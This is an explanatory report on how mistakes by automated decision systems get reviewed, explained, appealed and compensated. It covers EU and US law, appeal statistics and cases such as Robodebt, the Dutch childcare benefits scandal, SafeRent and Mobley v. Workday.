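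Some experts defer less to automated scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American college. For each applicant, admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The choice of model made little difference to their decisions. This is good evidence that the officers were not rubber-stamping the scores, but it does not show that they could recognise a wrong one, because officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result.

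### When review works

The best evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from a randomised trial in child protection in one large Colorado county (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random half of the families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

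Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, but they were better at choosing which ones to investigate. Investigators found earlier injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the group without scores. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, left them more time to consider what had changed and who was caring for the child.

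The trial measured harm through hospital records, and its result for a combined index of harm was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Fewer than 4% of the children were Black, so its encouraging findings about racial disparities are tentative. The county could not legally let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed. They concluded that social workers who had the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

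These social workers had most of what a reviewer needs. They heard the full allegation, which the algorithm did not use, before anyone looked up the score. They knew what information went into the score, could ignore it without professional consequences, and had to agree on a decision as a group. A quarter of their decisions took more than 15 minutes, while Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes to read five CVs. The trial did not vary these conditions separately, so it cannot show which mattered most.

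*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking reviewers to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance on it, although people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require this. An employer that chooses software by staff satisfaction might therefore choose the less effective design.

Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists this among the measures that still need testing. It could discourage justified overrides if agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes a form and a conversation with a supervisor. Asking reviewers for a brief reason whether they agree or disagree would reduce that difference in effort and leave a record for later checks.

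An organisation can also measure its reviewers' work by sampling. In the earlier example of random overrides, reviewers accepted 950 recommendations, 95 of them wrong. If a second reviewer reassessed 100 of those 950 cases without knowing the first result, she would expect to find about ten errors. Checking only the overrides would miss all of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the quality of oversight, partly because overseeing a system can erode the skills that oversight requires. Recruiters who regularly judged some applications without seeing the software's ranking would stay in practice, and the employer could compare their choices with the software's.

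Green would require agencies to prove that human review works before they rely on it. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision, give evidence that staff can oversee it, and win public approval. The Colorado trial is the kind of evidence Green has in mind. Where people cannot correct an algorithm's faults, Green wants the agency to improve it or stop using it and, in the case of police facial recognition, wants a ban.

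## Notice, explanation and appeal

If nobody catches a mistake before a decision takes effect, the affected person usually has to ask for a review afterwards. The applicant whose CV the software ranked below the cut-off has to learn that software ranked her, get reasons, decide to contest the result and have somebody review her case. Then the employer has to change its decision. Most people drop out along the way, few of them because a reviewer turned them down.

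### Why people drop out

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980), the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat set out to explain why so few injuries turn into disputes. They divided the process into naming, blaming and claiming. A person names an injury when she recognises that something has harmed her, blames when she holds somebody else responsible, and claims when she asks that party for a remedy. People who drop out early leave hardly any trace, so they are difficult to study.

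Automated decisions add obstacles at each stage. A rejected applicant may be unable to tell whether her CV was misread or other candidates were stronger, so she may never name the injury. If she does suspect a mistake, she may not know whether to blame the employer or the software company. She may also blame herself, and Felstiner and colleagues thought people who do that are less likely to complain. Claiming takes time and some confidence, and she may not want to annoy a company she hopes to work for. If she does complain, her complaint may be misdirected, as most of the test calls about hiring software to New York City's helpline were.

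In *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1980), Richard Miller and Austin Sarat used a survey of about 5,000 American households from the same period to estimate how many grievances lead to claims and court filings. For every 1,000 grievances of all kinds, there were 718 claims and 50 court filings. For every 1,000 discrimination grievances, there were 294 claims and eight court filings. These figures are old, and they leave out people who never realised that anything had gone wrong.

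### The arithmetic of attrition

The share of wrong decisions that appeals correct is the product of three other shares:

share corrected = share notified × share of those who appeal × share of appeals won

Suppose software wrongly rejects 1,000 people. The organisation tells 800 of them enough to know that they can appeal, 80 of those people appeal, and 64 of the appeals succeed. The other 936 decisions stay wrong, although the organisation can truthfully report that 80% of appeals succeed.

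| Situation | Notified | Appeal | Won | Corrected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 80% | 64 |
| Everybody is notified | 100% | 10% | 80% | 80 |
| Reviewers never miss a mistake | 80% | 10% | 100% | 80 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 80% | 20% | 80% | 128 |
| Hardly anyone is notified | 20% | 10% | 80% | 16 |

With these numbers, perfect reviewers would help 16 more people, while doubling the share who appeal would help 64 more. The steps may also affect one another. For example, a notice that explains how to appeal and how often appeals succeed could raise both of the first two shares.

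The formula can overstate how many people receive a remedy because it counts every successful appeal as one. An applicant who wins an appeal after the employer has filled the job may get only an apology.

### Notice and reasons in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable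 safeguards.

Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Where Article 22 applies, the organisation must also disclose that it makes automated decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It normally has a month to reply.

The word "solely" could have made both rights easy to avoid. A credit agency could say that it only calculates scores and that the bank decides. The bank could say that its own staff decide and that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

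#### SCHUFA

The EU Court of Justice dealt with that argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. A German woman had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, gave the lender a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to disclose which facts it had used and how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets.

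The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the lender usually doesn't have the information and the agency that calculates the score would not have to give it.

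The same reasoning could apply to a company whose software ranks job applicants, if the employer draws strongly on the ranking. But the court didn't define "strongly", and Article 22 probably wouldn't cover an employer whose recruiters give real weight to other evidence.

#### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the court considered what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested she couldn't afford it.

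The court held that a person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

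An organisation that cites trade secrets to withhold information must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. Member states cannot make a general rule that trade secrets always take priority. An applicant can therefore challenge the most common reason for refusal, though she may need to go to an authority or a court to do so.

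In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend both parts of this protection. One amendment would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The other would let organisations refuse access requests when people abuse them for purposes other than protecting their data. Critics feared that employers would use it against workers gathering evidence for a dispute.

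#### The AI Act

The AI Act covers many decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a person takes part in them. Under Article 26 of the Act, deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and public benefits.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's part in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.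 It does not include a right to have anyone reconsider the decision.

The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. The article is not in the chapter that legislators postponed, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in that chapter, so a bank that refuses to explain a credit decision in 2026 could argue that its system will not count as high-risk until December 2027.

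Under Article 85, which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle complainants to a ruling on their own cases. A job applicant's complaint might help to get a tool withdrawn without getting her the job.

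### Colorado and California

Colorado and California have rules on automated decisions due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's governor signed an act on 14 May 2026 that replaced an earlier AI law that had never taken effect. California's rules are regulations under its consumer privacy law. The table draws on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) and Zweifel-Keegan's comparison in *A view from DC* (2026).

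| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those that materially influence a decision | Those that make a decision without real human involvement |
| Notice before use | That the organisation uses such a tool; a prominent public notice is enough | Also how the tool works, people's rights and the alternative process |
| Reasons | A plain description of the tool's role, within 30 days of an adverse decision | On request, the tool's output, how it reached it and how the business used it |
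| Correction | Factual errors, but not scores, predictions or opinions | A general right in the privacy law, not mentioned in these rules |
| Review | Human review of an adverse decision | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

California's rules entitle people to more information than Colorado's act does, but they cover fewer decisions. A tool falls outside California's rules if a reviewer understands the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result. Colorado's act can cover a tool whose ranking affects the outcome, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. It also covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules leave out.

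Job applicants may get little from California's right of appeal. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses a tool only to assess how well someone would do a job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An applicant who thinks the tool does not work would first have to challenge the employer's assurance that it does.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version the Senate amended on 6 May, requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the same version, the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the review, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

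The attorney general's office has been writing rules to fill in the rest. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the August draft would require an organisation to acknowledge a request within ten days and finish the review within 45. Where possible, the organisation would have to suspend the decision in the meantime, which could matter a great deal to someone about to lose a benefit. The reviewer could not use automated decision-making technology in the review. Organisations would find it hardest to refuse a review where the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need.

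Business groups have tried to narrow the requirement for human review. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, asked for permission to refuse human review of high-volume decisions when it would be commercially unreasonable, as long as the person learned which criteria had led to the denial. Its examples were rejected job and credit card applications. Reviewing thousands of rejections would be expensive, but these are also the decisions where a single software fault can affect the most people, and a list of criteria would not help someone whose CV the software had misread.

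In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The office held a hearing on an interim draft on 26 October, and the act requires final rules by 1 January. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended because the AI company xAI had sued over the earlier law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the duties to begin on schedule.

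An applicant whose employer ignores her request for review cannot sue under the new act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must normally give the employer 60 days to fix the problem before taking action.

### Whether explanations help people to contest

An explanation of how a system works in general does not reveal a mistake in one person's case. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published in March 2026, recommends that employers keep a public register of the algorithms that manage workers. Each entry would explain in plain language what data the algorithm uses, where the data come from, how much each input matters and what part people play. A union could use the register to object to an unfair rule. A driver who has lost his account could learn from it that customer complaints count heavily, but not that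 the company attributed another driver's complaints to him.

A person affected by a decision would need an explanation of what the system did in their case. A useful explanation for a rejected job applicant might state that her score was 58, that the cut-off was 62, and that the software recorded no work between 2021 and 2023. If she was employed throughout those two years, she can identify the mistake and prove it.

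The kind of explanation suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which tells people what would have changed the result, may be less useful for an appeal. Suppose the employer tells the same applicant that one more year of experience would have got her an interview. This is good advice for her next application if her record is right, but if the record is wrong it only hints at the error, and she may conclude that she wasn't good enough. The explanation also doesn't show whether a year's experience should matter so much.

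Colorado's draft rules favour explanations that people can check. According to the law firm Seyfarth, people could obtain the data used in a decision, including scores, rankings and inferences about them, in a form that lets them decide whether to seek correction or review. Unexplained internal codes would not be enough. Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, warns employers that they would break the disclosure rule if they could not explain how a tool had influenced a decision. Employers would therefore have a reason to avoid software whose maker will not explain how its rankings work.

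#### What the experiments measured

Most experiments on explanations measure how people feel about a decision. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) presented 267 people with hypothetical loan decisions, varying the explanation, the human oversight and the chance to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either perception. Some participants found the extra information too much to take in.

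*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) compared several styles of explanation in three experiments. The style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles side by side, but a real applicant normally gets only one explanation.

People who feel better about a decision may be less likely to contest it. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave some users of a nutrition app explanations that contained no information. These users seemed to trust the app about as much as users who received real explanations, though only 30 people took part. John-Mathews (2022), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, argues from a randomised study that choosing explanations by how people react to them favours those least likely to prompt objections.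 A company that tests its rejection letters for customer satisfaction could unintentionally select such explanations.

None of these experiments followed real applicants to find out whether better explanations led to more successful appeals. Older evidence from credit reports comes closer, although it concerns access to data rather than explanations of a model. In a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2012, researchers reviewed credit reports with 1,001 consumers. About 26% found a potentially significant error, and 21% had at least one report changed after a dispute. For about 5%, the correction raised their credit score enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

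These people had free help, and many would probably not have read their reports closely without it. The study is therefore better evidence for giving people their own data and someone to help them check it than for sending every rejected applicant a longer letter.

### What happens to the appeals people make

#### Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. For many expensive treatments, doctors need the insurer's advance approval, called prior authorisation. Some insurers use AI in reviewing these requests, but the published data don't record which denials involved AI, so the figures describe appeals in general.

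In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Insurers therefore fully or partly reversed about 9.3% of all denials, or roughly 380,000.

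That leaves about 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. The share of mistakes among them is probably lower than 80%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But if only about one in ten was wrong, the system would have left as many mistakes in place as it corrected. Some reversals may also reflect paperwork missing from the first request, as KFF points out, but those denials still delay treatment, as mistaken ones do.

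The share of denials that people appeal has risen from 7.5% in 2019. It also varies between insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health. Centene denied 12.3% of requests and reversed 95.5% of the denials that people appealed. Such a high reversal rate suggests a problem with the first decision, whether in the insurer's criteria or in the information it receives.

By contrast, people in traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won only 28.7% of those appeals.

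#### Social media disputes in the European Union

Social media companies make so many moderation decisions that they rely heavily on automated systems. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports European Commission figures that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and won about 30% of the time. The rate depends on who complains and about what. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites tests by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. When HateAid challenged negative decisions, its success rate fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

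Article 21 of the Digital Services Act also lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, usually free of charge. The platform pays for the procedure and must engage in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and it took 65 days on average to decide.

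| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Found for the user by default because the platform did not send the content | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre therefore disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. Including default decisions would raise the figure to 88%, but that would mostly measure how often platforms failed to cooperate.

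People who had lost their accounts fared worst. Losing an account can cut off someone's income, and disputes over lost accounts quickly became the centre's most common kind, with more than 5,000 eligible cases. Platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. In the rest, users could receive only a default decision in their favour, and the centre describes weekly messages from frustrated users who had "won" without anyone examining their case.

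*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several of the dispute settlement bodies. Eder and Russo work for one of them, User Rights in Berlin, which found 84.4% of platforms' decisions unjustified. Much of that figure comes from cases with missing information. When User Rights carried out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time.

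Winning a dispute did not guarantee a remedy. User Rights found that users got what they had asked for (the return of their own post or the removal of someone else's) in 69% of cases involving TikTok and 53% of those involving LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% of those involving Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

When a reviewer can only make recommendations, the attrition formula must also include the share of decisions against the organisation that it carries out. If the organisation in the earlier example carried out half of them, 32 of the 1,000 people would get a remedy instead of 64.

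### From single appeals to a pattern

A successful appeal corrects one decision but usually leaves the software unchanged. The applicant knows only her own case. The recruiter who reviews it knows only the few cases they have been asked to review, and the company that made the software may never hear about any of them.

Suppose 50 employers use the same CV-ranking tool, and it wrongly rejects 40 applicants a year at each one. At the earlier rate of 64 corrections per 1,000 mistakes, each employer reverses two or three of these rejections a year. Suppose also that 60% of the wrongly rejected applicants had an employment gap, compared with 20% of all rejected applicants. An employer with three reversals might notice that two involved a gap. That would happen about one time in ten even if gaps made no difference, so the employer would have little reason to suspect the tool.

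The tool's maker could see far more if the employers sent it their results. Together they would have about 128 reversals. About 77 of these would involve a gap, compared with about 26 if the tool treated gaps fairly. The maker could then look for the fault and repair it for everyone, including people who never appealed.

This requires a log that somebody can analyse. For each appeal, the log would need to record the version of the software, the original output, the fact or judgement in dispute, the result and the reason for any reversal. The provider wouldn't need applicants' names, but it would need to know how many decisions each employer had made, because ten reversals in 100 decisions is a much higher rate than ten in 100,000.

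Appeals Centre Europe's records give some idea of what can be learned from such a log. The centre disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases where they had left up content reported as hate speech, and in 65% of those where they had removed posts about restricted goods. It has passed information to the European Commission for a report on the risks that platforms create. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use such trends to adjust the thresholds of their automated systems or retrain their moderators. Platforms that pay for each dispute would also save money by making fewer mistakes.

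A log of appeals can give a misleading picture of a tool's mistakes, because some people appeal more readily than others. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 graduates and 100 people who left school at 16. If 20% of the graduates and 5% of the school-leavers appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed, the log will contain 16 reversals for graduates and four for school-leavers. The tool would appear to make four times as many mistakes about graduates, although it made the same number about each group. An employer could correct for this by having someone re-examine a random sample of uncontested rejections.

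The law does little to ensure that providers learn of decisions reversed on appeal. Under the AI Act, deployers should inform providers, where relevant, about how high-risk systems perform, and providers should analyse such data, but the act does not specifically mention successful appeals. Colorado's act requires developers to send documentation to deployers, but the official summary lists no duty for deployers to send anything back.

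In Medicare Advantage, the government already collects the number of reversals from every insurer, but only as totals for each contract, which can cover several plans. Those totals don't show whether the reversals are concentrated in cancer treatment or nursing home stays. According to KFF, the agency that runs Medicare began a pilot in 2026 to collect the data by plan and type of service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

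## Regulators, courts and compensation

An organisation that loses an appeal can correct that one decision and carry on as before. Regulators and courts can force it to do more, and after some scandals governments have set up compensation schemes.

| Route | Who starts it | What they must prove | Who holds the evidence | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's order or fine | The regulator, after a complaint or on its own initiative | That the organisation broke a rule, usually without proof of harm to anyone in particular | The organisation, but the regulator can demand it | A fine, or an order to change or stop using the system |
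| Individual claim | The affected person | An unlawful act, a loss, and a causal link between them | Mostly the organisation, though a court may order disclosure | Compensation, a reversed decision, a ruling that the practice is unlawful |
| Class or collective action | A few people on behalf of many or, in the EU, an approved organisation | The same, and that the claims have enough in common to hear together | As above | Compensation for the group, changes to the system |
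| Public compensation scheme | The government; people then apply | Whatever the scheme demands, often only membership of the affected group | Mostly the government | Fixed or assessed payments, cancelled debts |

Fines normally go to the government, not to the people harmed. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for keeping data on the dual nationality of people who applied for childcare benefit. The administration had also used these data for automatic classification in its risk system, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the regulator called the processing discriminatory. In April 2022, the regulator fined the administration another €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office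 over personal data list* (2022). Both fines were paid by one part of the state to another, and none of the money went to the people affected.

An order to stop using a system can matter more than compensation. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a five-year ban on facial recognition surveillance by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, because the chain's system had wrongly matched shoppers to pictures of suspected shoplifters.

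Individual claims can bring compensation, but many people have too little at stake to sue. Suppose biased software reduced each applicant's chance of getting a job by five percentage points, and the job paid $10,000 more than the one she has. Her expected loss is $500, and a lawyer's fees could exceed that early in the case. Fifteen thousand such applicants have a combined expected loss of $7.5 million, and a law firm might take their case for a share of the proceeds.

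### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a simple rule and no machine learning. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She had truthfully reported no income while on benefits, so the system would flag a possible overpayment in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed.

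If she could not explain the discrepancy, the department recorded a debt. It had in effect reversed the burden of proof by making her show that she owed nothing. Beach (2026), the judge who later approved the compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

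Many people won individual appeals, but the scheme continued. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but decisions at that level of the tribunal were not public, and the department did not appeal to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. The scheme ended only in November 2019, when a test case brought by Deanna Amato was close to a hearing. The government conceded the case, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid.

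A class action began the same month. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved a settlement of about A$112 million on top of refunds. A royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year left out the word "averaging" and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

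These documents supported a claim of misfeasance in public office. The claimants would have had to prove that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and knew of or ignored the likely harm. Two members of the original class challenged the first settlement in September 2024, and the government agreed to a new one in 2025. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026, raising total compensation from A$112 million to as much as A$587 million. The documents probably explain much of the increase, but politics may have contributed. A different party was in power by then, and in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* its attorney-general, Rowland, blamed the previous government for the scheme.

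About 125,000 people registered for the new money, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). If all of them are eligible, the average payment will be roughly A$3,500 after A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. People who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than they owed under a later recalculation, can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment but must usually supply evidence. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the fixed payments to finish by March 2027 and the individual ones to start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

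SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that, about A$1.76 billion, appears to be unlawful debts, which the government was never owed and had to refund or cancel.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Machine learning played a part in the Dutch scandal, but people and rules caused most of the harm. From 2013, the benefits office used a model trained on past claims to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes, and staff checked the claims with the highest scores. The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then applied a very strict rule under which a parent could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Other parents came under suspicion, regardless of their score, because officials were investigating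 their childcare agency.

Parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict rule until October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the parents' treatment. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim and resigned in January 2021.

By October 2026 about 70,000 people had applied and the government had recognised 44,000 of them, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which a little over €1.7 billion was the main compensation, according to the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Parents received an average of about €40,400 after a full assessment.

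A flat payment was supposed to be quick, but officials still made mistakes in deciding who qualified. A fast first check turned away 14,805 parents whom officials recognised as victims on fuller examination. Even more parents may have been paid by mistake. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) reports that seven sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. At €30,000 each, that would total €600 million. The ministry disputes this in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), arguing that its records of letters sent cannot show how parents responded or whether officials treated them fairly.

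Parents with larger losses have waited longest. More than 20,000 had applied for further damages by June 2026. The ministry estimated that the committee assessing many of these claims would need at least another 10 to 20 years, so it began moving parents to faster routes, including one based on standard amounts. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), a foundation that runs another route was settling about 300 claims a month in September but needed to settle 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. Parents who want an individual calculation have to show that the benefit decision caused each loss, which can be very hard a decade later.

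Court orders have not sped up decisions much. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. Parents can claim a penalty payment for a missed deadline, but the Council of State concluded in June 2026 that penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Penalties, which taxpayers fund, cannot make an office decide faster if it lacks enough trained staff.

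New claims are still reaching the courts. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws (*Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). Eight days later, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

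### SafeRent

The Dutch and Australian governments ran the systems that harmed people. It's harder to establish who is responsible when one company makes the software and another uses it. SafeRent Solutions sells American landlords a score that predicts how reliable a tenant will be. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, which pays much of a poor tenant's rent directly to the landlord. She had references showing she had paid rent on time for 16 years, but the landlord rejected her because her score was too low.

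Louis and others sued in May 2022, alleging that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by relying on credit history and ignoring the voucher. They were claiming disparate impact, which means that a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. SafeRent answered that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claim proceed, so the applicants could seek evidence about SafeRent's secret formula.

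SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court gave final approval in November 2024. The company paid $2.275 million, about half of which went to the lawyers. It also agreed that for five years it would, broadly, not score applicants who use vouchers unless an outside organisation acceptable to both sides had validated the score. Newspapers reported a class of more than 400 people, all in Massachusetts, but the scoring restriction applied across the country, so it probably helped far more people than the payments did.

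### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. One rejection arrived at 1.50 am, less than an hour after he applied.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers if they had delegated part of their hiring decisions to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to opt in to a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Those claims rest on California law, and Law360 reported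 that Workday's headquarters in the state gave them enough of a basis to proceed (*Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

None of this decides whether Workday's software discriminated. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the age collective and to reject wider classes that could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

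- Workday made none of the hiring decisions, and each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them.
- Nothing shows that the software scored most of the people who joined.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained from the case contain no ages.
- Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

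The last point is a serious problem for the applicants, since an employer that never switched the software on cannot have used it to reject anybody. But the applicants could hardly have known which employers used it. Rejection letters rarely mention software, and Workday and its customers hold the records. The missing ages raise the same problem as the missing demographic data in New York's bias audits. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, most of its members would have to sue alone, and few would find that worthwhile.

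The table compares the four cases.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt | SafeRent | *Mobley v. Workday* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Machine-learning risk model, plus strict repayment rules | Simple averaging rule | Statistical score; the formula is secret, so machine learning is unconfirmed | Matching and ranking tools trained on data |
| Main route | Public scheme | Test case, then class action | Class action | Collective action and proposed class action |
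| Key dates | Risk model from 2013; scheme open until at least 2027 | 2015–2019; settlements in 2021 and 2026 | Sued in 2022; settled in 2024 | Sued in 2023; hearing in March 2027 |
| People affected | About 44,000 recognised parents, plus families | About 433,000 | More than 400 in the class | Unknown; over 15,000 have joined |
| Money | €1.7 billion in main compensation by the end of 2025 | Refunds, A$112 million and up to A$475 million more | $2.275 million, including lawyers' fees | None so far |
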